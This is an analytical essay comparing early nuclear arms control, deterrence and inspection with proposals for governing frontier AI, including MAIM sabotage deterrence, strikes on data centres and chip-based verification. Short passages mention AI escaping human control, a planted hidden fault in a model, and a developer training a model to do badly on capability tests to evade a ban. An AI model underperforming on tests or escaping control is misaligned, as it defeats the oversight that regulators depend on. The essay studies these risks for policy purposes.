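Critics often compare today's AI with a nuclear order that took decades to build. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, wrote in the magazine Asterisk that the IAEA can do its job because people agree on how to operate reactors safely and which activities to monitor. No such agreement exists for AI, but none existed for nuclear technology in 1946 either. That May, at Los Alamos, the physicist Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a reflector around a plutonium core. It slipped, and he died of radiation poisoning nine days later. His colleague Harry Daghlian had already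 died after an earlier accident with the same core.

Policymakers of the time also misjudged the technology's main chokepoint. General Groves secretly bought uranium through an Anglo-American trust set up in 1944, hoping to keep the metal from the Soviet Union for a long time. But the Soviets found ore in eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. American prospectors then found so much in the United States that by the late 1950s the government was limiting its purchases.

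Forecasts of nuclear progress were also poor. The United States estimated that the Soviet Union would have its first bomb in mid-1953 and gave 1950 as the "earliest possible date," but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

No control regime existed when nuclear weapons first appeared, and building one took decades. The IAEA began work in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. In its early years the treaty was, in the words of Asterisk, "more signal than barrier". Exporters drew up a common list of controlled nuclear goods only in 1974, the year of India's first test. Inspectors gained wider powers in the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Robichaud concludes that weak first rules for AI are no cause for despair, because rules can tighten as warnings accumulate.

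The comparison with 1945 to 1949 is a good reply to critics who say that AI lacks inspectors, treaties or agreed standards, but not to those who say that it lacks the properties that made inspectors useful. The nuclear regime had decades to mature because the fissile material needed for a bomb hardly changed. The computing needed for a given AI ability keeps shrinking, so if an AI regime took 25 years to mature, computing might no longer be a chokepoint by then.

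Timing also weakens the comparison. The bomb's early years created an opportunity for radical proposals, which Hatz, citing Zaidi and Dafoe, dates from 1944 to 1951. Hiroshima had shown everyone what was at stake. In 2023, Robichaud thought AI was closer to the nuclear science of the 1930s, when physicists could see that harm was possible but nobody knew what form it would take. AI has since become far more capable, but it has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima.

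### The spread that didn't happen

Forecasters underestimated the Soviet Union, then overestimated almost every other country. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. According to Asterisk, he was relying on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which forecast eight new nuclear states by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had the bomb by then. India and South Africa built it later, and the other four never did.

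After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did, and South Africa later gave up its weapons. About two dozen states could build a bomb today, but only nine have one.

The forecasters focused on which states could build a bomb and gave too little weight to which would want one. The United States promised to defend allies that did not build their own, and the Soviet Union restrained its allies. Export controls made a weapons programme slower and more expensive, and the threat of sanctions or air strikes made it riskier. In time, most governments came to see the bomb as something a respectable state does not have. The warnings may also have helped prevent the rapid spread they predicted, since fear of it pushed the two superpowers to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

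People who call the spread of dangerous AI inevitable are repeating Healey's argument, which was wrong. But a country would lose far more by giving up advanced AI than Sweden lost by giving up the bomb. Robichaud accepts this difference and recommends norms only against uses that are clearly open to abuse or could escape human control. Restraint also depends on how many people must agree to it. Nuclear restraint survived North Korea's decision to build a bomb because that bomb armed only North Korea, whereas a single developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model arms everyone who downloads them.

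### What supports a policy and what supports only urgency

Both technologies can cause harm across borders, which is a reason to require governments to warn their neighbours. Five months after Chernobyl, states adopted a convention that requires a government to report any nuclear accident that could affect another country. A similar duty could cover an escaped AI model or a failed experiment, because it would depend on neither scarce material nor a clear line between civilian and military use. The biological evidence also supports requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders, a measure that does not come from nuclear policy, because a would-be attacker still needs physical material however good the model's advice is.

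The concentration of frontier AI development in a few companies is a reason to supervise them closely, as long as the supervisors act within months. If one person has sole authority to release a model, that supports requiring a second signature, especially before a developer publishes the model's weights.

The builders' warnings and the disorder of the late 1940s are reasons to start early and accept imperfect rules, but they do not show which policy to choose. A government could respond with a licensing law, a treaty or a crash programme, and in 1945 the same alarm led to both the plan for international control and the arms race. The failed forecasts of the 1960s support even less. They show that restraint is possible when states can be given reasons to want it, but not what those reasons would be for a technology that most states want to use every day.

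## Crash programmes, deterrence and sabotage applied to AI

A government that fears a rival's progress in AI can try to get ahead, deter the rival from going further, or damage its programme. In the nuclear case, American governments raced Germany to build the bomb, deterred the Soviet Union from using it, and considered attacking China's nuclear plants before China had a bomb.

### Racing for a monopoly

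A crash programme needs a clear endpoint and a state that will own the result. Secrecy also helps, because rivals who don't know about the programme won't speed up their own work or interfere.

The Manhattan Project had a definite goal, which was to produce enough fissile material for a bomb and a design that would detonate it. General Groves could therefore pay for several routes to that goal at once, and he built three kinds of enrichment plant as well as the plutonium reactors. The scientists could also tell when an approach would not work. In 1944 they found that plutonium from the reactors would start reacting too early in a gun-type bomb, so Los Alamos gave up on that design for plutonium and concentrated on compressing the metal with explosives.

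Because the plants were secret, Germany and Japan had no reason to attack them. Secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union. Spies were one reason, but the physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn him.

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI, a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Gibbons quotes it. The commission described AGI both as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different goals, and neither has an agreed test. The proposed measures were more modest than the name suggests. The Defense Secretary would give AI supplies the highest priority in government orders, and Congress would fund multiyear contracts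 for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would still own the models.

A policy exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* illustrates such a race without a finish line. Participants faced a Chinese AGI "moonshot" while an American company asked their government for support. They had to judge whether the technical claims behind the Chinese timeline and the company's request were true. They often favoured more capital and looser energy rules, but a government in their position would be spending largely on the basis of claims made by the company seeking the money.

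The AI industry also has more money than the analogy with the Manhattan Project suggests. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $350 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres. A project that took the same share of American output today as the whole Manhattan Project did would cost less than that.

One argument for speed doesn't depend on winning the race. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the long one before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals have. A faster race could shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that competition already makes developers cut corners on safety, and that the consequences get worse as models improve. Kreps's argument also requires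 the race to be transparent, so it doesn't support a secret project like Los Alamos.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject the Manhattan Project idea for another reason. The plan assumes that rivals will accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of a catastrophe, instead of acting to prevent either. Rivals would have time to act, since satellites can photograph the data centres during construction.

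A crash programme for an AI monopoly therefore fails the test, unless a feedback loop in AI research turns a lead of months into a lasting one. Nobody would know in advance whether this would happen. A crash programme makes more sense when officials can check whether it has met its goal. For example, a government could repair the software that runs its power grid, or protect model weights to a fixed standard, and it would benefit even if a rival did the same.

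### The conditions of mutual assured destruction

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return. Each side needs weapons that would survive a surprise attack and must be able to identify its attacker. Retaliation must also be close to certain and do more damage than any government would accept. In the 1960s Robert McNamara put that level at a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

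When these conditions hold, waiting is safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this in a formula. A state gains from striking first only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the fixed cost of acting. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. With an even chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 102. With one chance in a hundred, it must be worth more than 10,000. Missile submarines kept π tiny, and so kept the peace.

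In the same paper's model of a race to AGI, a follower that waits has no second strike to fall back on. It is left with almost nothing if the leader succeeds, and is ruined along with the leader if the leader loses control of its AI.

That conclusion assumes that AGI would give its owner complete domination in every field. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it would not. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher at the same moment, in an operation it could never rehearse. The defender could respond with decoys, random movements and command systems cut off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it into a port beforehand. Fearon concludes that AGI would give limited leverage over a nuclear state, which weakens the case for extreme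 measures to stop a rival from getting it first.

Fearon's argument is strong, but it may not reassure leaders. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. A government might attack because it wrongly believed that its submarines were about to become detectable.

### Deterring a project instead of an attack

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for states to deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It is meant to provide some of the stability of MAD before superintelligence exists. The clearest trigger that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang name is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors.

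The sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival's project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders quietly spoil training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centres' power or cooling.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The saboteur threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The authors think bombing would probably be unnecessary. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds nuclear explosions high above the United States to the list, because their electromagnetic pulse could burn out electronics across the continent and set AI back by years.

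To keep this arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance which steps would provoke which responses. States would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and would let one another see more of their AI projects. They would also refrain from protecting those projects so heavily that sabotage stopped working. The precedent for this is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's missiles. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew.

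Promising to stay vulnerable is more awkward with AI than with nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM should not want developers to reach the highest level of security, because rivals would then be unable to monitor the project and could stop it only by force. But MAIM also requires keeping model weights from terrorists. Developers would therefore have to stop at about the third of RAND's five security levels, which would keep out a criminal gang but not Chinese intelligence. An intelligence service that can get in to sabotage a training run can probably also copy the weights.

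### Where the match with nuclear deterrence breaks

| Condition of MAD | Counterpart in MAIM | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger | A rival hands AI research over to AI | Poor, because the change is gradual and happens indoors |
| Weapons survive a surprise attack | The means of sabotage survive the rival's security measures | Partial, and it depends on the rival staying vulnerable |
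| Retaliation destroys the attacker's cities | Sabotage delays or ends an AI project | Poor, because the loss is bearable and partly reversible |
| The victim knows who attacked | The target knows who sabotaged it | Poor for covert sabotage, good for missiles |

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety answered the main criticisms of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say critics should not hold MAIM to the standards of MAD, because MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM stops a project before it succeeds. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This reply answers some objections, but it also removes most of the support that MAIM gets from the Cold War analogy in its name. If MAIM is a form of sabotage, it needs a threshold worth delaying and a target that is slow to replace.

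The threshold is hard to identify. AI already does most of the programming in AI research, and the move from there to "fully autonomous" research could happen in many small steps. Delaney warns that a state could add computing power gradually and never give its rival a clear moment to act. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might be over in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it lasting months to years.

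Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. But a government knows when it is attacking a power grid. Companies hand research over to AI one task at a time, for commercial reasons, and several openly plan to automate all of it, so they could cross China's line before anyone in the US government had decided to.

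The damage is also too small to deter in the way that nuclear retaliation does. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project gets sabotaged. Suppose success is worth W, sabotage works with probability s, and it costs the target X on top of the lost project. Racing then beats stopping whenever

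(1 − s)W > sX

If X is close to zero, a state should race even when sabotage nearly always works. If sabotage works nine times in ten, deterring the state from racing requires X to exceed a ninth of W, which is supposed to be the value of dominating the world.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, would learn which methods alarm others most, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring the warnings. They also think the threat could lead to agreements that states can verify. This is their most persuasive point, because an agreement changes what a state gets by stopping. Delaney suggests that China might offer to limit its own AI in exchange, and a state has much less reason to gamble if stopping would also stop its rival.

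Copies weaken the threat further. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but a developer can keep saved versions of a half-trained model elsewhere and resume training when it finds more computing power. Corrupting the model is in some ways a better attack, because every later copy contains the flaw. Delaney notes that China might not even need to corrupt the model, since the American armed forces might hesitate to trust it if China merely claimed to have planted a hidden fault.

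Hendrycks and Khoja say that the risk of sabotage deters a developer whether or not anyone can trace it. The threat of damage does deter either way, but the escalation ladder also uses early sabotage to send warnings. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so engineers might mistake an anonymous warning for a bug, fix it and carry on.

The targets are also civilian businesses. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates region went offline. Banking, payments and delivery apps stopped working. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026)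 describes the attack as probably the first deliberate air strike on data centres in a war. An Iranian news agency justified it by saying that the data centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The American armed forces run some of their computing on Amazon's services, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any of it. An attacker would find it hard to send a limited message about superintelligence if its strikes also cut off civilians' banking and payments.

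Jason Arnold raises the most general objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). MAIM works only if states can follow each other's progress, which he thinks is much harder than its proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right about that, and it is a good defence of MAIM as a forecast of what frightened governments will do, but a weaker defence of it as advice, because a government with a policy of threatening sabotage could take drastic action on bad information.

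Delaney separates the forecast from the advice. For the forecast to come true, China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, China must act on that fear strongly enough to delay American AI by six months, and the United States must back down. He puts the probabilities of these steps at 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, for a combined probability of about 25 per cent. These estimates are one analyst's judgement. Mueller suggests that China may be content to let the Americans go first, steal what it can, and put the technology to use faster, which would be a reason to lower them.

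Several of MAIM's critics at RAND would rather make states less vulnerable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) says the United States should build AI infrastructure that can withstand attack and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. This idea also comes from the Cold War, when missile submarines stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

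Resilience conflicts with MAIM over data centres, which must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work. Resilience passes the test more easily, because a state can back up its models, spread out its computing and protect its nuclear command systems without knowing where the threshold lies or what its rival has. But protecting a project also makes it harder for anyone to stop, even when it is about to lose control of its AI. MAIM could stop such a project in time only if somebody noticed the danger, so it is best understood as a threat of delay, useful for a few years while AI still depends on a small number of enormous sites.

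### What preventive attacks have achieved

A preventive attack aims to cripple a programme before it produces a weapon. It makes sense only if the attacker can find the parts that matter, the target would take a long time to replace them, and the delay is worth the retaliation.

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme, an episode that Hendrycks and colleagues mention as a precedent. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Khrushchev about joint or American action against the programme. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study the next year argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the military balance enough to justify an attack, and that an attack would only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month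 later.

China's first nuclear test showed how an attack might have gone wrong. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium enriched at Lanzhou. Bombers sent to destroy the supposed source of plutonium could have left Lanzhou untouched. The feared result did not follow either. The United States deterred a nuclear China much as it deterred the Soviet Union, and President Nixon visited Beijing within eight years of the test.

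Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but that Iran has not said what became of its highly enriched uranium. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. In the quarter before November 2026, they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that the IAEA's estimate of the stockpile still dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began.

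The agency had planned to spend that day inspecting a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the day before. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

The missing uranium matters because a small hidden plant could still enrich it enough for a bomb. On Holdren's figures, one bomb's worth needs about 140 more separative work units. By a rough calculation, 200 hidden centrifuges, each doing five units a year, would need about seven weeks, compared with less than a day for Iran's plants before the strikes. The strikes lengthened the time Iran would need, and eighteen months later it has shown no sign of having a bomb. But they did more damage to the plants than to the enriched uranium, and left outsiders unable to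 see the state of either. The attackers targeted nuclear sites again in the war that began in February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

### Data centres as targets

A data centre is much easier to hit than an enrichment plant under a mountain. The United States dropped twelve of its heaviest bombs, each weighing more than 13 tonnes, on the enrichment plant at Fordow, whereas Iran disabled Amazon data centres with drones that carry a warhead of around 50 kilograms. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that large data centres are difficult to put underground because they give off so much heat.

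Keeping a country from rebuilding is harder. Suppose its computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate, and an attacker destroys 90 per cent of it but leaves the chip factories alone. If deliveries continue as planned, computing power after t years is

K(t) = K₀ × (2.6ᵗ − 0.9)

where K₀ is the amount before the attack. The country is back to K₀ in about eight months. After two years it is less than two months behind where it would have been without the attack.

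*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* reaches a similar result with a more detailed model, which combines forecasts of computing power with a forecast of how fast AI will improve its own methods. Strikes on the largest data centres alone make little difference. Strikes on the factories that make and package advanced chips can delay a rival nearly ten times as long, but only if they come before the rival has installed the chips it needs. Governments are least likely to agree to an attack that early, since they would have little evidence that superintelligence was coming. In every version of the model, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed the rival by three years at most, even when the attacker kept destroying new data centres as they opened.

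The target can also respond by concentrating its remaining computing power in one company. Suppose its leading AI company has a fifth of the country's computing power. If an attacker destroys half of the total and the government gives the company nine tenths of what remains, the company ends up with 45 per cent of the original total, more than twice what it started with. In the model, concentrating computing power in this way nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories.

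These results depend on a forecast in which AI speeds up its own development, and on a government willing to pay for rebuilding while under attack, which investors might well refuse to do. If AI research still needs people, it would also be harder to make up for lost chips with better methods, and the delay could be longer. But the model covers only computing power, and it already requires hitting several dozen sites.

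Many of those sites would belong to a country with nuclear weapons. China in 1964 and Iran in 2025 had none, which made attacking them thinkable. In 1969, after China had acquired them, Soviet diplomats asked how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear plants, and the Soviet Union then held back. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have both had nuclear weapons for more than sixty years, so neither can bomb the other's AI programme without risking nuclear retaliation.

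Covert cyberattacks carry less risk of war, and they too have been used against a nuclear programme. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz by making them spin at the wrong speeds. Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before. Such an attack also exposes the software flaws it relies on, which can then be fixed, and AI developers now have models that are very good at finding the remaining flaws.

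## Non-proliferation, test bans and inspection applied to AI

If two governments can't safely stop each other's AI programmes by force, they can still try to limit them by agreement. After 1945 governments tried several kinds of agreement on nuclear weapons, and the most ambitious would have handed the whole technology to an international body.

### Taking the technology out of national hands

In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal finished a plan that Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants had drafted. Its premise was that inspection alone would never be enough. Under the plan, as described in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a United Nations authority would own all the raw material for fission and run every dangerous plant itself. It would spread the plants across countries so that no state would have most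 of them if the arrangement collapsed. States could keep civilian power stations, which would run on material "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it, something the drafters wrongly thought was possible.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the official American version that June, made the plan harder for Moscow to accept. No state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end, so it could learn what the Soviets had and then withdraw. Henry Wallace, the Commerce Secretary, objected that the Soviets' only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted them to give up both at once. Andrei Gromyko's counter-proposal reversed the order by having states destroy all bombs within three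 months. They would keep the veto and punish violators under their own laws. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would not have saved the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years and to give them leverage. Nobody found a sequence of steps toward international control that would keep both sides safe along the way.

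International ownership requires that the key material be scarce and found in few places, and that governments be able to hand it over. AI meets the first condition only at the frontier, where training takes enormous data centres. An authority that took over all of those would still not control open-weight models, which are months behind the leading ones. Governments would also have to obtain the data centres from the companies that own them. The problem of sequence would return too, because the natural first step is to declare every chip, and China would lose more by doing so if it has chips that Washington doesn't know about. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the value of nuclear weapons levels off, but they see no such plateau for AI, so a state that gave up AI would be giving up something whose value might keep growing.

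Oppenheimer's group had to balance nuclear plants between countries. An international AI laboratory would avoid this difficulty because it could give each member a copy of the model weights. If the arrangement collapsed, the members would have equally good models, though not equal numbers of chips.

Belfield proposes something narrower, a partnership of the United States, its allies and AI companies that would carry out the largest training runs at secure sites. It is more practical because the members already trust one another. But China would be outside it, at least at first, and would see it as a crash programme with more members.

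### The non-proliferation bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear states promise to negotiate disarmament. By Baker's count, all but ten states have bound themselves not to acquire the weapons, and five of those ten are the recognised nuclear states.

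Each state declares how much material it has and where. Inspectors then check each plant's books much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the amount of nuclear material a plant should have and the amount inspectors measure is rarely zero, even when none has been diverted, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by one per cent. The gap is then 80 kilograms, ten times what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras and check that the building matches its plans.

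None of this helps with a plant the state never declared. Iraq came close to a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and governments then agreed to stronger rules that let inspectors look elsewhere. Inspectors depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. Baker finds no known major failure of the stronger system, although it has faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating.

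Belfield's counterpart for AI has two parts. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier training and check that each country's regulator enforces them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Members would start with a registry of chips, then add random audits, and later rely on features built into the chips.

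The nuclear treaty requires non-nuclear states to give up the military use of fission, so inspectors must be able to distinguish military from civilian use. Belfield's agreement would let members train models for any purpose under supervision, so it would matter less that AI's civilian and military uses look alike. However, the supervision would also have to cover defence ministries, the customers least likely to accept it.

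The agreement still depends on chips being scarce, because the reward it offers, access to chips, loses value as buyers turn to smugglers, rent computing abroad or make their own chips. China is the hardest case because it is both the main target and the country with the best prospects of managing without that access. Counting chips also isn't enough. In a year, 100,000 Nvidia H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ useful operations. If inspectors could not account for one per cent of that, the missing computation would be enough to train a model above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

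### Using the delay

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes two aims that people often confuse. A government may want to track the most capable models at any given time, or it may want to keep a particular ability, such as help with making smallpox, from everyone who might misuse it. The second aim gets steadily harder because the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb had fallen every year. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective, and eventually the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

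Toner would use the time between when an AI ability first appears and when it becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer" for building defences. Power grid operators could rework their security, and governments could screen DNA orders, monitor disease and stockpile protective equipment. Some limits on access help by lengthening the buffer, and forecasts help by letting preparation start earlier. Toner doesn't extend the argument to the risk of losing control of AI, and she admits that very fast progress could leave too little time to prepare.

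Recent experience suggests that there is already little time to prepare defenses before an AI ability spreads. Open models follow the best closed ones within months, while maintainers have patched only a small share of the software flaws that Anthropic reported, and a new vaccine or national monitoring system usually takes longer than a patch. A few extra months could therefore matter a great deal, which is a better argument for chip and security controls than the hope of excluding others permanently. A non-proliferation treaty for AI cannot keep an ability from spreading for good, but it can work as a delay if governments use the time to prepare.

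Horowitz and Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, would drop the nuclear model and build on bodies that set standards for widely used technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, prefer staged approval like the US Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, along with an international scientific panel like the one on climate change.

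International standards bodies work because their members want the benefits of compliance. An airline that ignores aviation standards can't land abroad, and a company whose AI model fails an agreed test could similarly lose foreign customers. But the aviation convention exempts military aircraft, and the International Telecommunication Union leaves its members free to run their own military radio. Standards bodies suit products that companies want to sell, but they would do little about a secret military model or a terrorist who downloads an old model.

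### Three inspections or seven

A test ban works only if weapon builders need the test and outsiders can detect it. In the early 1960s this was true of atmospheric explosions, which spread fallout. It was only partly true of underground explosions, because seismometers could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted the right to visit suspicious sites, and it argued with the Soviet Union for years about how many visits to allow.

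In 1960 the United States had suggested 20 on-site inspections a year to verify a test ban. In early February 1963 its official position was ten, but William Foster, the head of its disarmament agency, thought six would be enough, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*. Later that month the Americans came down to seven, while the Soviets said they might agree to two or three, as Time reported that year. A misunderstanding had already strained the talks. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* says that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had discussed numbers with a Soviet deputy minister without an interpreter. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten, but the Soviets said they had heard two to four.

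In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) sees both sides' figures as political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not as seismological findings. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin said much the same of his own side's offer, calling it a gesture of goodwill to help the Americans with their internal difficulties.

Still, the difference between three and seven was worth arguing about. Foster expected 40 or 50 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union, and thought intelligence might explain as many as half. Suppose 25 were left, *n* of them secret tests, and inspectors visited *k* at random and always recognised a test site. The chance of catching at least one test is

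1 − C(25 − n, k) / C(25, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a single test, it is 12 per cent with three visits and 28 per cent with seven. For a series of five tests, it is 50 per cent with three and 84 per cent with seven. Foster's staff likewise thought that the Soviets could probably get away with one small test, or perhaps a few, but not with a useful series.

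On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. He told the American delegation that inspectors would spy, and compared its assurances to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and not the bacon. Ten days later the negotiators agreed on a treaty that needed no inspectors because it banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) credits the treaty with greatly reducing fallout. But testing continued underground for three more decades, partly because Kennedy had promised his generals a vigorous underground programme in return for their support. Public pressure for a complete ban also weakened once the most visible tests had stopped.

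### What an AI ban would count

A ban on AI development could count training runs, capabilities or deployments.

Training runs are the easiest to define, by the number of operations and chips they use, but a developer can split one run into many jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could have been hidden among cloud customers as 58 separate jobs. Start-ups have also trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, though these models had at most 10 billion weights and were far smaller than the leading ones. If governments banned only the giant data centres that satellites can see, developers would have good reason to improve such methods, much as the 1963 treaty moved nuclear testing underground.

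A ban on capabilities would most directly target what people fear. Baker gives the example of a rule that training must stop once a model reaches a set level of skill at cyberattacks. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and the developer would want it to fail the test. A bomb-builder needs its test to succeed, so an explosion is reliable evidence of what it has. An AI developer that would have to stop training after a high score could train its model to do badly on the test, or avoid drawing out its full ability.

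A ban on public deployments would be the easiest to check, but it would miss models that developers use only internally, including for AI research. AI development and deployment give outsiders no signal comparable to the fallout from a nuclear test, so an AI test ban would need inspectors, which the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not.

### Proof of compliance and exposure of secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so often pay for arms races that an agreement could prevent. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state can prove its honesty by allowing inspections. But inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting.

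Their model shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the rival detects one that has not yet succeeded. The programme costs k. Success is worth G more to the cheat than being caught and punished, and S is what the agreement saves the two sides together. Leaving out a discount for the future, an agreement can hold only if

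[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

With λ = 0.1, S = 10 and k = 1, the rival must detect cheating at least 44 per cent of the time if G is 60 and at least 89 per cent if G is 100. If G is 120, no rate of detection is high enough. Inspectors raise τ, but what they learn may also give their own government such an advantage that it prefers to break the agreement and attack.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or aircraft, because those limits would have required inspection. Britain resisted inspectors because they would have discovered how low its stocks were. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed people in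 the inspection teams, so Saddam had reason to obstruct inspectors even after he had no weapons programmes left to hide. Coe and Vaynman therefore reject the American investigators' view that he obstructed them to deter Iran.

The trade-off between verification and secrecy does not always prevent agreement. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on medium-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. It later agreed with the Soviet Union to monitor a single factory, using a sensor that revealed little more than whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type.

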